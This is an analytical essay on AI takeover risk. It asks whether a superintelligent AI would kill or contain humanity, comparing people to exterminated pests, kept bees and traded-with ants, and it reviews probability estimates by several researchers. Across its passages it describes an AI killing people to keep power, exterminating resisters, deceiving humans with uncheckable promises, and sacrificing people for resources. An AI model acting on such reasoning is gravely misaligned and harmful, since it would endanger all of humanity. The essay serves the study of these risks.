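A reader of Greenblatt's notes shared many of his intuitions but gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that AIs would care about people even a little, compared with his 85%. The reader put the chance that AIs would get this concern from training at about 1%. The reader argued that if developers had instilled real concern for people, the AIs would probably not have taken over. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with complete power and no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone, so lowering only his 85% estimate to 15% brings the result close to Soares's.

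Others thought that Greenblatt had underestimated the risk that an AI would kill people to gain or keep power. One argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to guard against sabotage or a competing AI, and that its plans would be simpler without people. Greenblatt had noted that most human coups kill few people. His critics replied that coup leaders want subjects to rule, while an AI might have no use for them. He answered that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI able to build up its power gradually might do better by avoiding it. Both arguments concern an AI strong enough to defeat humanity but not strong enough to ignore it.

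*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) argues that an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely. Levin expects either few deaths or almost complete extermination. One of his analogies is to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest. He also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly.

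His best argument is that people would resist. If they saw industrial growth destroying their habitat, they would fight rather than wait to die as a by-product, and either they would win or the AI would have a reason to exterminate them as a threat. A conflict over resources can thus turn the losing side into a pest, as it did with wolves once ranchers had filled the buffalo's land with cattle. An AI so strong that resistance hardly inconvenienced it would have less reason to exterminate people.

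Levin gives a 29% chance that nearly everyone dies, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people do, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. He says this amounts to an expected death toll of about 89% of humanity if there is a takeover. That figure makes sense if the 63% covers the cases without a takeover. Near-total death then accounts for 29 of the remaining 37 points, or 78%, and the other 8 points add about 11% if half of humanity dies on average in those cases.

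Soares and Yudkowsky are more pessimistic still. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. They say the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is not a claim of certainty, and compare it to saying "You'll die!" to a friend who is about to drink poison.

These estimates differ partly because the writers count different outcomes as survival. Levin's 29% includes a future in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might move them into shelters and let the oceans boil, because preserving the Earth would take more resources. An AI that only wanted humanity to survive could keep a small minimum number of people, like the 100 wolves that Idaho has to keep.

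## How far humans resemble pests

People differ in several ways from the animals they have exterminated. People could at least try to negotiate with an AI, whereas Idaho's wolves could not negotiate the minimum population that protects them. Some of the other differences would make people easier to kill.

| Feature | Wolves, rats, insects and other pests | People facing a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
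| Gap in ability | Very large, but many pests survive it | Unknown, possibly larger |
| Threat they pose | What they eat or carry | What they might build, including a rival AI |
| Speed of breeding | From about 20% a year (horses) to many times over within months (rats) | At most about 4% a year |
| Places to hide | Sewers, forests, marshes | Almost anywhere, but people need supplies and leave traces |
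| Usefulness | Usually none to whoever wants them dead | Considerable at first, perhaps none later |
| Ability to bargain | None | Good, if the AI has a reason to listen |
| Made the stronger party | No | Yes |

The table leaves out moral standing, which would protect people only from an AI that recognized it.

### Ability, threat and breeding

Pests can survive even when humans are far more capable than they are. *People and Wildlife, Conflict or Co-existence?* (Woodroffe, Thirgood and Rabinowitz, 2005) points out that people still need traps for mice and cockroaches.

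Those animals replace their losses quickly, but people breed slowly. The Hutterites of North America had the fastest sustained growth of any well-documented human population, at about 4% a year. By the formula for the killing threshold, an enemy could stop that growth by killing about 4% of people each year. The threshold is 17% for feral horses and roughly 76% for coyotes.

Humans' slow breeding also weakens the reason for killing the last survivors. Ten surviving goats can rebuild a herd of 1,000 in about eight years. Ten people, growing in number by 2% a year, about the fastest the world's population has ever grown, would need more than 230 years to reach 1,000. Even then, 1,000 people could not run a chip factory. An AI that had destroyed civilization would have plenty of time to decide what to do about the survivors.

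People would respond to an extermination campaign in ways that no pest can. Some of the last American wolves learned to avoid traps, but they could not stop the Department of Agriculture from setting more. People who discovered that an AI was trying to exterminate them would look for its weak points and share what they found. A failed attempt would therefore harm an AI much more than a failed poisoning harms a city with rats. This gives the AI strong reasons not to begin until it is almost sure of winning and not to stop halfway.

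People could also prepare to hide, whereas a rat doesn't know that anyone is planning to poison it. But people need food and warmth, and they seldom live alone. Living in groups can be dangerous for hunted animals. When a farmer shot a Carolina parakeet, the rest of the flock hovered screaming over the body, so he could easily shoot them too. Elephants do better by moving away from places where people have killed other elephants, but that works only if they have somewhere else to go.

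Losing a few members can also harm the rest of a group. Woodroffe and colleagues describe a community of about 80 chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire that lost seven males in a crop-raiding incident. Researchers believed the loss left the community less able to fend off leopards, which then killed many of the remaining chimpanzees. Humans depend on one another far more than chimpanzees do, and most people would soon be in trouble without power stations, lorries and fertilizer.

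### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues that this isn't because ants have nothing to offer. They could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and looking for leaks inside walls, and they could agree to stay out of kitchens.

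Grace estimated what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allowed $5 to draw them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and a colony that took three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot would move about 70 grams a day. That is more than the 50 grams of crumbs she supposed might fall each day, so the ants could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

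Grace argues that nobody hires ants because nobody can tell them what to do or explain that they will get sugar for doing it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so they would not face this communication barrier, even if an AI had many ideas that people could never understand. The offer "leave this building and I won't hurt you" is simple enough for both sides to understand. She accepts that AIs may eventually do everything people can do, but thinks people might stay useful for some time before then.

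One reply to Grace gave four conditions for trade with ants: people would have to be able to communicate with them easily, the ants would have to keep their bargains, there would have to be tasks they could do reliably, and people would have to have no way of getting those tasks done with fewer resources. People could probably meet the first three conditions in dealing with an AI. According to the reply, they would fail the fourth, because a superintelligence could build machines that did any human job with fewer resources. Soares and Mohseni make the same objection to Thompson's idea of taxing people. Grace has shown that weak beings are not necessarily useless, but this does not answer the objection, because people could become both weak and useless.

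People might not meet the second condition either. Suppose each worker earns an AI $100, but one in a hundred hates it enough to do $20,000 of damage. A hundred workers would bring in at most $10,000 and cost it $20,000. The AI could search and watch workers, as employers do, but this would use up some of the profit.

Communication can also help the stronger side cheat. People know a little about the chemical signals and tastes that ants respond to, and mostly use this knowledge to get ants to carry poison back to their nests. An AI that understood people much better than they understood it could make promises they couldn't check. Bargaining protects the weaker party only if the stronger one would lose something by breaking its word.

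Another difficulty with bargaining for ants to leave a house is that the ants never agreed the house belonged to anyone. In the discussion of Grace's argument, one commenter imagined the ants offering to leave for $1, since poisoning them would cost $20. Another thought people would call this extortion and use the poison. Whether an animal is a pest depends partly on who claims the place where it lives. An AI that had claimed the land under a city might see the residents as trespassers demanding money, however well they argued.

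### Bees

Nyhus (2016) observes in *Human–Wildlife Conflict and Coexistence* that people have eradicated dangerous species and domesticated valuable ones. Honeybees are a good test of how much usefulness alone helps an animal, because they pollinate crops and make honey but cannot bargain with people.

Honeybees' usefulness has kept them alive. Beekeepers house them, treat their diseases and feed them through the winter. But they also truck the hives from farm to farm, kill queens that perform badly and control the bees' breeding, sometimes by artificial insemination. The biologist Thomas Seeley has said he doesn't think anybody disputes that free-living bees have "a better, easier life".

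An AI that taxed people, as Thompson imagines, could be like a beekeeper who leaves the bees enough honey for the winter. It could also be like the many beekeepers who take most of the honey and replace it with syrup because that is more profitable. If honey sells for $6 a kilogram and sugar costs $1, replacing 20 kilograms earns an extra $100 a hive, and the bees still survive to make more. An AI that needed human labour could likewise keep people on whatever was cheapest, so long as they went on working.

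Being useful doesn't guarantee an animal's numbers either. American beekeepers had about six million colonies in 1947 and now have about 2.5 million. Wild bees have sometimes done worse. Bumblebees also pollinate crops, but only half of the bumblebee species that lived in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there in 2013. One likely reason is that a beekeeper profits from keeping her own hives alive, while a farmer who protects wild bees shares the benefit with other farmers nearby. People might be in the same position as wild bees if many AIs found humans slightly useful but no single AI gained much by supporting them.

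An animal can also lose its protection when people find a substitute. Before they had horses, people in ancient Syria and Mesopotamia bred wild asses with donkeys and used the hybrids to pull wagons. The Syrian wild ass resisted domestication, horses took over the work, and hunters had wiped out the ass by the late 1920s. One commenter offered this as a warning to people who expect to trade with AIs. The warning is fair, although the ass survived for nearly four thousand years after horses replaced it, mostly because hunters lacked good enough rifles.

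Bees therefore give some support to both sides. They show that a powerful species may keep a weak one alive for its own benefit without any agreement, which makes Grace's emphasis on communication look too strong. But the weak species is still being kept for use, which is very different from being a trading partner.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

The comparison so far has used a few well-known animals. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to use the whole record. He looked for reference classes, groups of past events that the arrival of a superhuman AI might resemble, and measured how often those events had ended badly. Forecasters often start from such a rate and then adjust it. One of his classes was the arrival of a species much more capable than those already there.

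About half of all species of megafauna, animals heavier than roughly 44 kilograms, died out shortly after people arrived. But Freitas-Groff thought humans might be unrepresentative, because other apes are also clever and, as far as he knew, had not driven anything extinct. He therefore divided the human figures by the number of great apes, and then by the number of primates.

| What disappeared | Humans alone | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over all primates |
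|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera (groups of related species) | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species (projected for the next 100 years) | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He also looked at mammals that people had introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores did not raise it. His measures therefore range from 0 to 67%.

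Averaging over other apes has a larger effect than anything else in the table. It is hard to justify because it makes the estimated danger from AI depend on how biologists classify orangutans, which can't affect the actual danger. In 2017, zoologists decided that some of Sumatra's orangutans were a separate species, which raised the number of great ape species, including humans, from seven to eight. With seven, the same method would have given 7.1% instead of 6.25%.

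The more serious problem is that a gorilla's advantage over the animals around it is nothing like a superintelligence's advantage over people, so the gorilla's harmlessness is little evidence that a superintelligence would be harmless. Freitas-Groff's averaging makes sense if one doubts that a new AI would be more like a human than a gorilla, but anyone who accepts that it would be a superintelligence should give most weight to the first column.

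The share of species lost depends heavily on which species one counts. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that 102 of the more than 22,000 genera examined disappeared in the last 500 years, which is less than 0.5%. Even among mammals the loss is below 2%, according to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, compared with 67% for megafauna genera over a much longer period. The higher figure may fit people better because they are large, slow-breeding mammals, but they are also far more numerous and widespread than any mammoth was, which suggests a lower one.

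Freitas-Groff combined his measures by taking weighted averages. For the first fifty years after a superhuman AI arrives, the ordinary average for this class was 6.7%, and the geometric average was 0.5%. They differ because a few high numbers can greatly raise an ordinary average, while very low ones greatly reduce a geometric average. For instance, the ordinary average of 50% and 0.5% is about 25%, but the geometric average is 5%.

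He then added other classes, including earlier inventions, faulty products and natural disasters. His estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the classes. He expected AI to control between 5% and 60% of the resources people have now. That share is much larger than the chance of extinction, which fits the idea that a dominant AI might contain people instead of killing them. He described the work as rough and meant the figures as a starting point for argument.

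### How many extinctions were deliberate

Even a perfect count of lost species would not test the pest analogy, because people destroyed species for different reasons. They hunted mammoths and giant ground sloths for meat. They burned forests and grassland, which changed what other animals could eat, and predators that relied on large herbivores starved. The climate was also changing. Some hunters must have killed lions out of fear, but such fear can hardly account for the loss of half the world's megafauna.

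Freitas-Groff recognized that the causes of animal extinctions might not apply to AI. He argued that disease, hunting and the other causes all involved a species expanding into an ecosystem "without regard to neighboring species", and that an AI might do the same. This is reasonable, but it makes his figures evidence for Soares's argument about resources, with little bearing on whether an AI would remove people as a threat.

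Deliberate persecution seems to explain very few extinctions. Woodroffe and colleagues write that it has wiped out only "a handful of species", and they name four:

- The Falkland Islands wolf, which killed sheep, was extinct by 1876.
- The Guadalupe caracara, a Mexican bird of prey that people accused of killing young goats, was gone by 1900. Collectors took the last few.
- The Carolina parakeet, which ate fruit crops, disappeared in the early twentieth century.
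- The thylacine followed in the 1930s.

The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* counts 711 vertebrates that are known or presumed to have died out since 1500. The four persecuted species are about 0.6% of that total. Even if the true number were four times as high, it would be only a little over 2%.

Conservationists seldom record persecution as a separate threat. *The greatest threats to species* (Hogue and Breon, 2022) found, in a random sample of 2,155 threatened species, that habitat destruction was the main danger for 71.3% and overexploitation for 7.4%. Killing pests would normally count as overexploitation, along with fishing, poaching and the pet trade. *Classification of direct threats to the conservation of ecosystems and species 4.0* (Salafsky, Relton and colleagues, 2024), which updates the standard list of threats, puts trophy hunting and the killing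 of crop-raiding animals in the same category. So persecution is probably the main danger for well under 7.4% of threatened species.

*Diel niche variation in mammalian declines in the Anthropocene* treats conflict with people as a separate cause of decline from hunting and habitat loss. But killing that arises from this conflict often goes unrecorded. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* explains that much of it is illegal, so officials have counts of licensed hunting but usually none of persecuted animals.

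Few extinctions were deliberate, but this doesn't mean that species people wanted to be rid of were usually safe. Suppose people had tried to exterminate only ten vertebrate species and had succeeded with four. Those four would still be 0.6% of all extinctions, but the chance of surviving such a campaign would have been only 60%. That chance matters most for the analogy, and it is unknown because nobody seems to have counted the species that people seriously tried to wipe out.

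Most campaigns aimed to remove a species from a particular area, not to drive it extinct. Ranchers in Wyoming, for example, wanted wolves out of Wyoming and didn't care how many lived in the Yukon. Lost range is therefore a better measure of the campaigns' success than the number of extinctions. Woodroffe and colleagues report that wolves lost nearly eight million square kilometres of North America, that African wild dogs vanished from 25 of the 39 countries they had lived in, and that a government poisoning campaign helped reduce the range of prairie dogs by more than 98% between 1900 and 1960.

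The Falkland Islands wolf, the caracara and the thylacine each lived only on an island or a small group of islands, so a local campaign could wipe out each species. People live only on Earth, and an AI that feared them might have no reason to stop at a border, so in this respect they are more like the thylacine than the grey wolf.

### The Rocky Mountain locust

A species can also be a hated pest and die out for some other reason. The Rocky Mountain locust was probably the most destructive insect in American history. From 1874 to 1877 its swarms stripped crops across the Great Plains, and Congress set up an Entomological Commission to study and control it, according to *Control of Pest Grasshoppers in North America*. An interview in Cabinet (2007) describes how many communities took the 1875 swarm as a sign that the world would soon end.

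People tried to destroy the locust. In 1877 Missouri offered a bounty of up to $1 a bushel, and Nebraska required able-bodied men to spend at least two days killing locusts at hatching time or pay a fine. These measures could not have made much difference to swarms that covered whole counties. Yet the locust died out, and collectors caught the last living ones in 1902.

The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood gave the most likely explanation for the locust's extinction in 2003, in High Country News' *The death of the Super Hopper*. He compared the locust to the monarch butterfly, which spreads across North America in summer but winters in a few patches of Mexican forest. A logging crew could destroy the monarch in weeks by cutting down those patches. Between outbreaks, the locust likewise retreated to river valleys in Wyoming and Montana, which settlers wanted for farms. The settlers ploughed the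 ground where it laid its eggs, flooded fields for irrigation and let cattle trample the stream banks. Mental Floss' *The Locust that Ate the American West* quotes his conclusion that the pioneers "unknowingly wiped out locust sanctuaries".

Nobody watched this happen, so the explanation is an inference. Another theory attributes the extinction to alfalfa, which settlers planted throughout the breeding area and which stunted young grasshoppers in laboratory tests. *Insights into the neutral and adaptive processes shaping the spatial distribution*, a 2020 genetic study of another species, still described the extinction as inexplicable. But in both leading theories, farming caused the extinction and the bounties contributed little.

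The locust was a pest that people wanted gone, but its extinction was probably a by-product of other human activity, so counting it as a successful eradication would get the cause wrong. An estimate of how often people exterminate pests could easily include similar mistakes, because historians have better records of bounties than of trampled eggs.

Species need different protection from extinction as a by-product than from deliberate eradication. The locust would have been no safer if it had stopped eating crops, because the settlers would still have wanted the valleys. Similarly, being harmless would not protect people from an AI that wanted their resources.

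One important difference is that the settlers did not know they were destroying the locust's last refuge, while a superintelligence that covered the Earth with factories would know exactly what this would do to people. People did much of their damage to other species out of ignorance, and some changed course after learning of it, as governments did when they began protecting the monarch butterfly's forests. A superintelligence could avoid such accidents if it wanted to, so if it killed people as a by-product, it would have foreseen their deaths and gone ahead anyway.

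### Chimpanzees, mice and successors

All these comparisons assume that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this is the whole explanation. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Intelligence may matter only above some level, or only in combination with language, hands and the ability to pass knowledge from one generation to the next.

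Carlsmith's point is a good reason not to expect every increase in intelligence to bring power over everyone else. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would also be better than people at persuading, organizing and inventing. An AI also learns from much of what people have written, so it doesn't need thousands of years to build its own culture. And people did not need much culture to be dangerous, since most of the megafauna had died out before anyone could write.

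His other, more hopeful caveat is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people choose how to train an AI, what to reward it for and whether to release it. Wolves had no influence on what ranchers wanted, so the history of pests contains no evidence about how well the weaker side can shape the stronger one. In the nearest case, people were the stronger side, and they turned wolves into dogs by breeding the ones that suited them.

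Shaping a successor is hard, even for makers who are able to do it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them. In one story, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies to spear them. The anteaters eat some of the ants before the humans kill them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they could not have imagined a farm. In another story, the humans may do only things that ants can recognize, so they aren't allowed to use a medicine against a fungus that is killing the colonies, even though they understand the fungus.

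Conitzer concludes that no set of instructions from the ants seems entirely satisfactory. But he is asking how a vastly superior mind could do everything its makers would want, which is much more than leaving them alive. In a later story, the humans treat the anthill as sacred. They spread through the galaxy, guard the Earth against meteorites and never change the way ants live. He worries that the ants might have liked to see other planets, though this outcome would largely satisfy ants that only wanted to avoid extermination.
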